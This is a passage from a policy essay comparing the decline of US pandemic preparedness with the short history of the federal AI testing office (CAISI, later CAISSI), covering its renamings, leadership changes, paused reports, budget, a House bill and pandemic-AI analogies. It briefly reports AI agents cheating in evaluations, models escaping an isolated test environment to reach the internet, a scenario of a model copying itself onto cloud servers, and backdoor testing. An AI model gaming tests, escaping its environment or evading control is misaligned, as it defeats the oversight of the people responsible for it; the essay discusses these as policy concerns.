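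The United States ranked first on the index but had the 41st lowest mortality ratio among the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study. It also ranked 30th on risk environment, the only category still associated with lower mortality in all three sets of death estimates. That category includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government.

These studies modestly support the view that preparedness saves lives in general. They provide very little evidence about the American decline, because they compare countries with one another rather than the United States over time. Such comparisons could not isolate the effect of closing one small office.

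### Leaders who ignore advice

Bollyky and colleagues suggest that preparedness scores miss "poor leadership and dysfunctional political environments". Keeping more experts may achieve little if leaders disregard them, and events in early 2020 offer some support for this. On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier of CDC warned the public to expect severe illness and significant disruption to daily life. Former officials told the Senate committee that nothing in her briefing was inaccurate. The White House responded by demanding to approve CDC's public statements, and it barred the agency from holding briefings from 10 March to 11 June.

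This objection applies most strongly to the White House office, whose influence depends on whether the president and senior advisers listen. If they would have ignored the directorate, closing it may have done little harm. But Trump did take some advice. He restricted travel from China in January and accepted nationwide measures in March, so better advice in February might have had some effect.

The objection is weaker for supplies and laboratories. Nurses could have used stockpiled masks whatever the president thought of the virus, as long as someone agreed to ship them. A working test would have found cases in February even if the administration's policy had stayed the same. The administration also made good use of scientific capacity that earlier governments had maintained. Its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, built on years of federally funded research and helped produce a vaccine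 in record time.

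## The federal AI testing office from 2023 to 2026

The United States has had a federal office for testing advanced AI models since November 2023. Like the White House pandemic directorate in 2017, it survived a change of president, and its specialists still test new models, some of them before release. But by November 2026 the office had been renamed twice and had only an acting head. It had a budget of about $10 million a year, and Congress had never passed a law establishing it.

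### What the office tests

Biden's Commerce Department created the office as the AI Safety Institute (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies.

The office mainly works on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In a typical evaluation, testers give a model tasks in one of these fields, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. They record how well it performs and whether its safeguards make it refuse. The office also compares American models with foreign ones and looks for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave.

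The office depends on voluntary agreements to see American models before the public does. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced that it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research.

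The office has no power to demand a model, delay its release or make a company fix a flaw. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the office's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington but notes that nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to them. That year the administration used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The office had apparently tested the technology a few days earlier, but in Transformer's account the test results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders.

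### The changes of name and mission

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had been bracing for changes since Trump's inauguration and did not take part in an AI summit in Paris in early 2025. The administration dropped the name in that headline and in June renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

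Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. He had sounded more supportive a few days earlier, when, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he described a place where people could ask "Is this a safe model?" and said the government would not regulate the answer.

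The office's mission changed less than its name. An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay inside the institute. Its mission statement now includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task more for a trade office than a laboratory. The office is also meant to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This may exclude little of a rare-risk office's work. Such an office mainly studies events that have not happened, but a test can demonstrate that a model is able to help with an attack before anyone has tried one.

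The office has also lost staff, though it is unclear how many. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions departures and calls the office "tiny". Some of the best-known specialists stayed. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, was still the office's head of AI safety in July 2026.

The office's third name was part of a wider change in vocabulary. In 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By mid-October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Security Agency (NSA) now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, so the new name is weak evidence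 of what the administration thinks of this particular office.

### Directors and reports in 2026

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Commerce picks Collin Burns as director, drops him within days and appoints Chris Fall |
| May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements |
| 2 June | Trump orders a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, run by other agencies |
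| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told the office to pause its public reports |
| 25 June | A House committee approves a bill to put the office into law |
| 20 July | News breaks of Fall's resignation; Arvind Raman, NIST's director, becomes acting head |
| August | Democrats in both chambers ask the administration to explain its testing policy |
| October | News breaks that three senior officials will report to the White House |
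| 24 November | The office publishes draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users |

Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts differ on how far his appointment got. Mitchell, who spoke to the Commerce Department, writes that the department chose Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Most other outlets report that Burns had been in the job for four days. MeriTalk repeats a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

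Although there is a reasonable argument against letting a company's former employee run the tests of its products, an administration that rules out people from a leading developer has far fewer candidates. Much of the expertise in testing these models is inside the companies that build them, and Christiano came from one too.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. When he resigned after three months, a Commerce Department official said that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called him "the next Director" and did not mention a time limit.

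Raman then took over while continuing to run NIST, whose work ranges from fire safety to neutron research. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November, nearly sixteen weeks later, that there still wasn't one. An acting head can keep tests going but may find it harder to hire people or win disputes with other agencies, especially while doing a second job.

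The pause in public reports followed Trump's order of 2 June. He told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to build a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. He also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Under the order, companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days.

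A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the office to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, adds that the office would keep testing models internally and that some officials thought Trump had given a new group work the office was already doing.

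The risk of misuse was a serious reason to leave dangerous details out of reports, but a less persuasive reason to withhold whole reports. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's abilities might help them do so.

Complaints came from both parties and began before August. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the office publish again where possible. Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the office's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

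In early August a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses advanced models and limits access to them (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity*, 2026). In their letter they asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days and called for a public framework set out in law (U.S. Senate, 2026). The same month, Londoño (2026) criticised the secrecy from a libertarian perspective in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published on the Cato Institute's website.

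Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked the department to justify, by 1 September, the loss of two directors, the removal of information about the office's agreements with companies, and the blocking of its reports. Citing press reports, Khanna described Fall's departure as an ouster, but the department called it a resignation.

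### What the office still produces

After the June instruction, the office published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the office and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it wrote in November that the office "has stopped publishing its research".

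So the pause seems to have mainly affected reports on American models, which the office sees early and its voluntary partners sell. Reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan told the office to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and to publish the results as appropriate, but Khanna cites reports that it no longer publishes such findings.

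Much of the office's other output is advice on how to test AI properly. In early 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on making test results valid and repeatable. It has also published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, since a model that finds the answer key may look more capable than it is. According to a list of updates from NIST, the office has also agreed to help evaluate AI products that the federal government is considering buying, which gives it some everyday work.

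In October the office, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operators' control (NSA, 2026). Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports ten practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are the closest the office's recent work comes to a pandemic plan, but all ten are voluntary and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

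The office's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, also came out in October. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and Scale AI, which builds such tests, developed this one with the office. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its 600 questions, which cover subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

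Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse. The DualChem questions are ambiguous, because a chemist could use the same process to make something useful or dangerous. Scale tested about 30 models on them. The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Even when a model identified that an answer could be misused, it usually answered anyway.

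The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The results are useful to a government, but Scale hopes to build similar tests for other subjects, so it has an interest in showing that such tests are needed.

The partnership also moved slowly. The government and Scale announced it in February 2025 and published their first benchmark 20 months later. Developers released several generations of models in that time.

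The latest publication is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released on 24 November. Uplift is how much a model helps someone do things they could not have done with their own knowledge, and it is probably the most important quantity in judging whether AI makes weapons easier to build. The office is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

### The budget and the British comparison

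Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the office for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This matches the usual figure of $10 million a year for the office's budget, but makes it a ceiling. Ten million dollars is less than 2 percent of what the national stockpile received in 2020.

Transformer puts the office's funding for 2026 higher, at about $15 million. The difference comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. Like emergency money after an epidemic, the loan will run out, and the office will then need regular funding.

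Britain's AI Security Institute is several times larger. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer writes that Britain's institute has "almost six times" the funding and more than three times the staff. The two ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan:

$10 million × 8 = $80 million

$15 million × 6 = $90 million.

Both therefore imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. These estimates are derived from press reports, not from the British government's accounts.

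The comparison somewhat understates what the United States spends on testing AI, because the NSA and other agencies do some of it from their own budgets. The American office is also closer to the developers and can draw on the rest of NIST. Even so, its small size seems to have limited its results. Developers usually publish a document describing how they tested a new model. Transformer found that the documents for three American models, Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none by the American office, though the American testers may have reported flaws privately.

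Britain's institute has more money than the American office and more influence within its own government, though neither can give companies orders. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the national cybersecurity agency.

### Closer to the White House

In October the office's relationship with the White House became more direct. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three of the office's senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the office's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes its AI decisions. Two former officials later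 told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal.

Critics fear that the office will lose its independence and that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, including findings on cybersecurity and biological weapons. The risk is greater because the administration relies heavily on the companies' goodwill. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. A testing office with a reputation for honest measurement would be an obvious choice to do the checking.

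Other people expect the move to give the office more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because independence is of limited use if officials don't consult the office's specialists. The office had little say in the decisions about Mythos and Fable, despite being a respected laboratory inside the Commerce Department. Beth Cameron had made a similar argument about the pandemic directorate, which lost some of its access to senior officials in the 2018 merger.

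The record so far slightly supports the critics. According to The Information, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the office about six months earlier, which would be around April. In those months the office lost two directors and most of its freedom to publish, and Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials who stopped the reports. Closer supervision did not bring the office more money, though Congress controls most of its funding.

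Both sides could be right, since the specialists may have more influence over decisions inside the government while people outside learn less about what they found. That would be reasonable if testing were mainly meant to advise the president, but customers, researchers and Congress also use the results, and they cannot tell whether an unpublished report was ignored. The move also takes three senior people out of the daily work of a small office that already shares its head with NIST.

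### The House bill

The office has funding, but FedScoop reports that the executive branch set it up without a formal mandate from Congress. A commerce secretary could therefore close it or change its purpose again without Congress having to repeal a law.

On 18 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would establish the office by law within NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. It also calls for a study of whether to move the office elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there, and whether to give it more powers. The original sponsors include Republicans and a Democrat, and the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously a week after its introduction.

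The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. That is twice the current appropriation, but still only about a quarter of the British budget implied by the press estimates. Congress would also still have to appropriate the money each year. The amount would not rise with prices. If inflation averaged 2.5 percent, the last year's $20 million would buy only what

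$20 million / 1.025^5 ≈ $17.7 million

buys in the first.

Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but then withdrew the amendment. Transformer explains that a House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also conceded that nobody yet knew how much money the office needed. HHS had the same problem with the stockpile for years. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger amount and promised to work on the figure before the bill went further.

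Obernolte also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the office could hire. The House Science Committee accepted a Democratic amendment that would legally require the office to track how far AI is taking over AI research. Many specialists consider this development especially dangerous because AI that improves itself could advance faster than anyone can test it.

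Even this law might not make the office permanent. According to PRIA, a website that analyses legislation, the section creating the office would expire five years after enactment. Congress would then have to renew it, and the lapse of the main pandemic law in 2023 shows how easily Congress can miss a renewal. A fixed term would at least make members decide whether the office is still useful.

Earlier that month, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who also sponsored the latest pandemic renewal, had published a more ambitious draft called the Great American AI Act. It would give the office $100 million and stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports. The office would move out of NIST and license private auditors. The largest developers would have to hire one but could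 ignore its recommendations. According to Transformer, the limits on state laws had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress because most Democrats found them too broad. Obernolte's narrower bill omits those limits.

The narrower bill appears to have stalled after the committee vote. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after 25 June. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if both chambers have not passed it by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that interest might stay low until "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked", after which Congress might suddenly want a much stronger office.

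## Where the comparison between pandemics and AI holds and where it fails

Charlie Bullock forecasts that Congress may take little interest in CAISSI, the AI testing office, until something scary happens. Congress has funded pandemic preparedness in this way since the anthrax letters. CAISSI also shares some of the pandemic programmes' weaknesses, especially frequent reorganisation and warnings that no agency has to act on. But the two risks differ in important ways, and CAISSI struggled in 2026 even though the public was paying close attention to AI.

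### Krakovna's essay and the replies

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, compared the pandemic with AI in the first months of COVID-19, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Takeoff" is the transition to AI powerful enough to transform the world. Paul Christiano, who later joined the government's AI testing office, had called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year (1.19^4 ≈ 2), so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

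Krakovna concluded from the response to COVID-19 that, unless institutions improve, a slow AI takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one. In a slow takeoff, governments could learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that they had all three advantages before COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with SARS, but its lessons did not prepare them for a virus that spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to buy masks or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as no worse than influenza.

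Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety, replied with three objections. First, he argued that COVID-19 brought many new problems, whereas the causes of AI misbehaviour would probably change little as systems became more powerful. Second, governments took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for an AI takeoff lasting years. Third, people can decide not to deploy a dangerous AI system but cannot stop every new disease from appearing. Shah gave up part of the first objection after another reader pointed out that governments had also failed at familiar problems. Krakovna added that anyone expecting a respiratory pandemic could have predicted the mask shortage, and mask manufacturers had predicted it in 2009.

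Another reader thought a pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, while gradually improving AI would be as obvious as cars. Krakovna answered that the response in 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, but general readiness before 2020 resembled a slow one. The years before 2020 are the more useful comparison for a government office, since the stockpile went without new masks for a decade. Krakovna was not very confident in the analogy. In a later review of the essay, she noted that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so institutions may improve with practice, at least with familiar kinds of warnings.

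*Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, by Akash Wasil, proposed the White House pandemic office, OPPR, as a model for AI emergencies because its duties included clarifying which agency does what, running drills and advising the president directly. OPPR had lost all its staff by mid-2025, so an AI office modelled on it would need more than well-chosen duties to last. In China, a standards committee has already adopted the country's four-phase emergency system, which is used for disease outbreaks, for AI incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

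Neely (2026), in *Pandemic-preparedness analogy for AI governance*, limits the comparison to "the funding psychology," meaning that readiness looks boring before a crisis, so nobody gets credit for it. Neely also writes that an AI incident differs from a pathogen because nothing in it replicates through a population by itself. The point about funding doesn't depend on this claim, which may be too strong because some scenarios that worry specialists involve an AI system copying itself.

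### The five causes of decline

The table compares what weakened pandemic preparedness with CAISSI's first three years.

| Cause | Pandemic preparedness | CAISSI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | White House units closed in 2001, 2009 and 2018 | Applies clearly |
| Upkeep crowding out new needs | Expiring drugs and vaccines used up the stockpile's money | Plausible, since tests date quickly |
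| Slow budget loss | Two main grants lost half or more of their value | Too early to tell |
| Warnings without owners | Exercise findings had no agency or deadline | Applies, most of all to loss of control |
| Weak electoral reward | Voters heard little about prevention | Uncertain, since concern about AI is high |

Reorganisation has disrupted CAISSI at least as much as it disrupted the pandemic office. The administration has changed the office's name twice, and CAISSI lost two directors in 2026 without Congress repealing any law. But CAISSI's senior officials began moving from the Commerce Department towards the White House in 2026, whereas the coordination of pandemic policy moved from the White House to HHS in 2018.

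The two moves are hard to compare because the staffs had different jobs. The pandemic directorate coordinated departments, which is easier from the White House. CAISI mainly measures what AI models can do, and working closer to the president would not make its measurements more accurate.

CAISSI may also have too many superiors, since the commerce secretary and two White House officials share its management. In the same month as the planned move, according to Reuters, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar and told him to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead. The confusion over Ebola in 2014 began with a similar division of responsibility. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, had proposed a simpler arrangement in which the testing office would lead on AI risks across the government.

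Unlike the stockpile, CAISSI has no warehouse to maintain, but its tests can become outdated within months, as models learn to answer the questions or gain abilities that no test covers. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* describes an international expert review which suggests that AI systems are improving faster than the methods for checking them. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of tests costs $2 million and stays useful for six months. Keeping it current would cost $4 million a year, or two-fifths of CAISSI's budget, while $2 million of masks lasting ten years would cost $200,000 a year.

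CAISI therefore depends much more on its staff and their methods than on anything it could store. Most of the goods in a stockpile can still be usable after two years of neglect, but a testing office that stopped work for two years would probably have to start again. Constant testing of new models might also leave little time to study dangers that no existing model poses, though it is unclear whether this has happened.

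Three years is too short to show slow budget loss. CDC's preparedness grant lost about 3.9 percent of its value a year, and at that rate an office would lose only 11 percent in three years. CAISSI has faced a more visible threat. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) mentions proposals to cut the budget of CAISSI's parent institute by more than 40 percent. People can organise against a cut that size, and Congress still gave CAISSI its usual amount for 2026.

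A steady budget may still buy less each year. CAISI hires from the same small group of specialists as the AI companies, so the same money pays for fewer staff when specialists' salaries rise. It also has more to test as models gain abilities.

The closest parallel is perhaps the lack of anyone responsible for acting on warnings. Wasil asked what the government should do once a test finds a dangerous ability. Biden's 2023 order on AI required agencies to run tests but did not specify a response. It also left unclear which agency, if any, was responsible for AI systems that escape human control. Trump later rescinded the order.

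In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown. They then rate what governments would need in four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They found that existing institutions could handle part of the work in biological and cyber crises but were much less ready for loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities they rated had no substitute, so a gap in any one of those 12 could ruin the response. These results are tentative because the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 abilities.

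According to CNAS, on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and gaining unauthorised internet access. Voluntary guidance that CAISI helped write followed in October. That was faster than the follow-up to most pandemic exercises, but the guidance leaves the repairs to the companies.

### Public attention in autumn 2026

Krakovna had expected people to keep calling AI risk overblown until late in AI's development. By September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 86 percent wanted AI developers to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

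In one poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten people in the same poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

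Inattention alone cannot explain CAISSI's weakness. The polls came after the office had lost its directors and much of its freedom to publish, but the public was worried earlier. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives already had that worry in 2023, the year the office opened. Other causes seem more important, and they can arise even when a government is paying full attention. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. Agencies also disagreed about who should do the testing, and some officials had security reasons for keeping results secret.

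Voters who are highly concerned about AI also may not reward a politician who funds the office, since many have probably never heard of it. In Labow's figures, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Either party could still gain voters' trust on AI, but a voter who trusts neither may doubt that the money would do any good.

Concern about AI is also becoming more partisan. YouGov found that by 2026 the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity had risen to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44 percent. COVID-19 is a warning. Sharma and colleagues list denialism, misinformation and resistance to public health measures among the factors now worsening the cycle of panic and neglect. If AI risk becomes mainly a liberal cause, CAISSI's funding could depend on who wins elections even while most of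 the public remains worried.

A calm period may be a better time to prepare than a scare. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that governments can agree on AI crisis plans more easily in calm periods because they do not have to find the money at once or settle the most disputed questions. This is reasonable advice for international agreements, but Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia also made influenza plans without finding the money at once, and nobody paid for them.

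### Differences between the two risks

Epidemics recur often enough that economists can roughly estimate their yearly cost. AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, so estimates of that risk rest on judgement. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* cites two. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 percent unless governments regulate it strongly. Spread evenly over those periods, the estimates come to about 0.05 and 0.35 percent a year. The second is about seven times the first, but the two rest on different conditions and cover somewhat different outcomes.

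Spreading the risk evenly across years is misleading, because the danger depends on systems that do not exist yet. Quiet years are also weaker evidence about AI than about influenza, because a year without an AI disaster is mostly evidence about that year's models. In the earlier invented example, officials needed about 46 quiet years to justify closing a prevention programme, even assuming the same risk every year. A quiet decade therefore gives a budget committee little reason to close CAISSI, but CAISSI cannot use past disasters to show how large its budget should be.

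Planners have proposed two ways around this. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends requiring them to price severe AI risks too. This would give Congress an estimate of the damage, but not of its likelihood.

Mengesha and colleagues chose eight deliberately varied scenarios for each kind of crisis, without assigning probabilities, and looked for abilities that would help in many of them. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only abilities that could decide the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions met this test in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use met it in 32 percent. The exact ranking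 is uncertain, but the lesson from COVID-19 is similar. Coordination is useful in almost any emergency, but responders also need supplies such as masks.

Preparing for a wide variety of emergencies is especially important for AI because its dangers have less in common than epidemics do. Wasil notes that every pandemic involves a biological agent, while AI emergencies could come from terrorists, foreign governments or the AI systems themselves. Masks stocked for influenza also worked against a coronavirus, but preparations for an AI-assisted cyberattack might be useless against another kind of AI emergency. American planners have been too narrow before. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national scenarios once used for federal emergency planning were about terrorism.

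CAISI also depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily, which pandemic agencies mostly did not. ABC News contrasts its voluntary agreements with the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. CNAS warns that this kind of cooperation already faces hurdles and will probably become inadequate as companies have more to lose by being open. The closest pandemic parallel is January 2020, when the CDC could only offer to send a team to China and wait for an answer.

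The same companies also give CAISSI allies that the White House pandemic office never had. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to ABC News. IFP, a Washington research group, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international agreements. Such support could protect CAISSI's budget, much as drug makers' interests may have protected the stockpile's spending on anthrax. But an office that needs the goodwill of the companies it tests may hesitate to publish bad results.

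A more encouraging difference is that CAISSI has work to do every week, because new AI models arrive constantly. Its staff can practise their main skill on real cases and, if the White House lets them publish their work, show Congress what they produced that year. In this respect CAISSI resembles ASPR more than the old global health security directorate. But practice in finding dangers does little to prepare anyone to manage an emergency. For that, CNAS recommends regular exercises with companies and several agencies.

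The comparison matters least where the two risks overlap, because no analogy is needed if AI helps cause a pandemic. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, argues that AI raises the risk of pandemics by tutoring people in laboratory work, so preparing for pandemics is also a defence against AI. He cites an Anthropic report on five cases in which researchers used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, though their intentions were unknown. If someone did start an epidemic with the help of AI, the country would need the same masks, laboratories and health departments as in 2020, so the decline of those programmes directly weakens its defence against AI.

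### People who reject the comparison

Some critics think the talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI panic* (2026) argues that governments can manage AI as they do other critical technologies, with testing, outside audits and clear standards, and notes that aviation regulators do not need to build aircraft. If that is right, the country needs an ordinary regulator more than a rare-risk office. But CAISI has none of an aviation regulator's powers, so even then the government would need a stronger role than it has now.

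In *Preparedness*, Vighi (2026) distrusts the idea of preparedness. He discusses warnings that AI-enabled cyberattacks could be as dramatic as COVID-19, and suggests that fear of such attacks may protect the economic system that created the danger. The stockpile's $1.7 billion of purchases from one manufacturer show that preparedness can enrich a supplier. That is a reason to check who benefits from a programme, but not evidence that the risk is small.

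Others reject the comparison because they think it is too optimistic. COVID-19 gave governments weeks of warning and years to recover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted in New Humanist, believes that if anyone builds superintelligence, "everyone dies", which would leave no chance to recover or restock. The Progressive makes the milder point that people might not recognize an AI catastrophe until it was too late.

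That argument is strongest against plans that rely on responding after a catastrophe begins. It applies less to smaller incidents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects even with safeguards, although it acknowledges that preparing for unknown ones is difficult. It also isn't an argument against testing models before deployment. If a catastrophe would leave no time to respond, the government would have to find the danger beforehand and be able to stop the project. CAISSI can look for dangers only when a company lets it, and it cannot stop a project.

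## Which safeguards have kept rare-risk capacity alive

Governments have tried to protect rare-risk offices by funding them years in advance, giving them a dedicated tax and writing targets into law. All three methods have worked somewhere for a while, but they have also failed, often because they protected an office's income or legal existence without protecting its staff.

### BioShield's ten-year appropriation

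Project BioShield, the federal fund for countermeasures without a commercial market, is the main American test of long-term preparedness funding. Drug companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a nerve-agent treatment that might never sell. Under a 2004 law, HHS could promise to buy a product at a set price and quantity up to eight years before delivery, a limit later raised to ten. At first HHS could pay only after a company had delivered a substantial part of the order, so companies had to trust that HHS would still have the money years later.

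Developers considered a separate, already funded account essential to taking part in Project BioShield, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011). Congress therefore appropriated $5.593 billion at once for purchases from fiscal year 2004 to 2013. In the first five years, it took back only $25 million, less than half of 1 percent.

Congress moved money out of the account every year starting in fiscal year 2009. The Congressional Research Service report *The Project BioShield Act* puts the total removed by 2013 at $2.291 billion, or about 41 percent. Industry representatives complained that the transfers made it harder to raise capital, because investors again had to guess what a future Congress would do.

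The transfers did less damage than their total would lead one to expect. About 80 percent of the money went to developing new countermeasures, some of which HHS might later buy. HHS was also spending slowly, with purchases averaging $320 million a year by 2011, when Congress had expected about $560 million. The largest early contract, $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine, had collapsed in 2006 when the company missed a milestone. If Congress had left the account alone, HHS would have needed to spend about $1 billion a year from 2011 to 2013 to use it up.

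A large unspent balance also attracts attempts to spend it on other things. In 2010, the House passed a bill that would have taken up to $2 billion from BioShield to offset other spending, including disaster relief and summer jobs, but the final law did not take the money.

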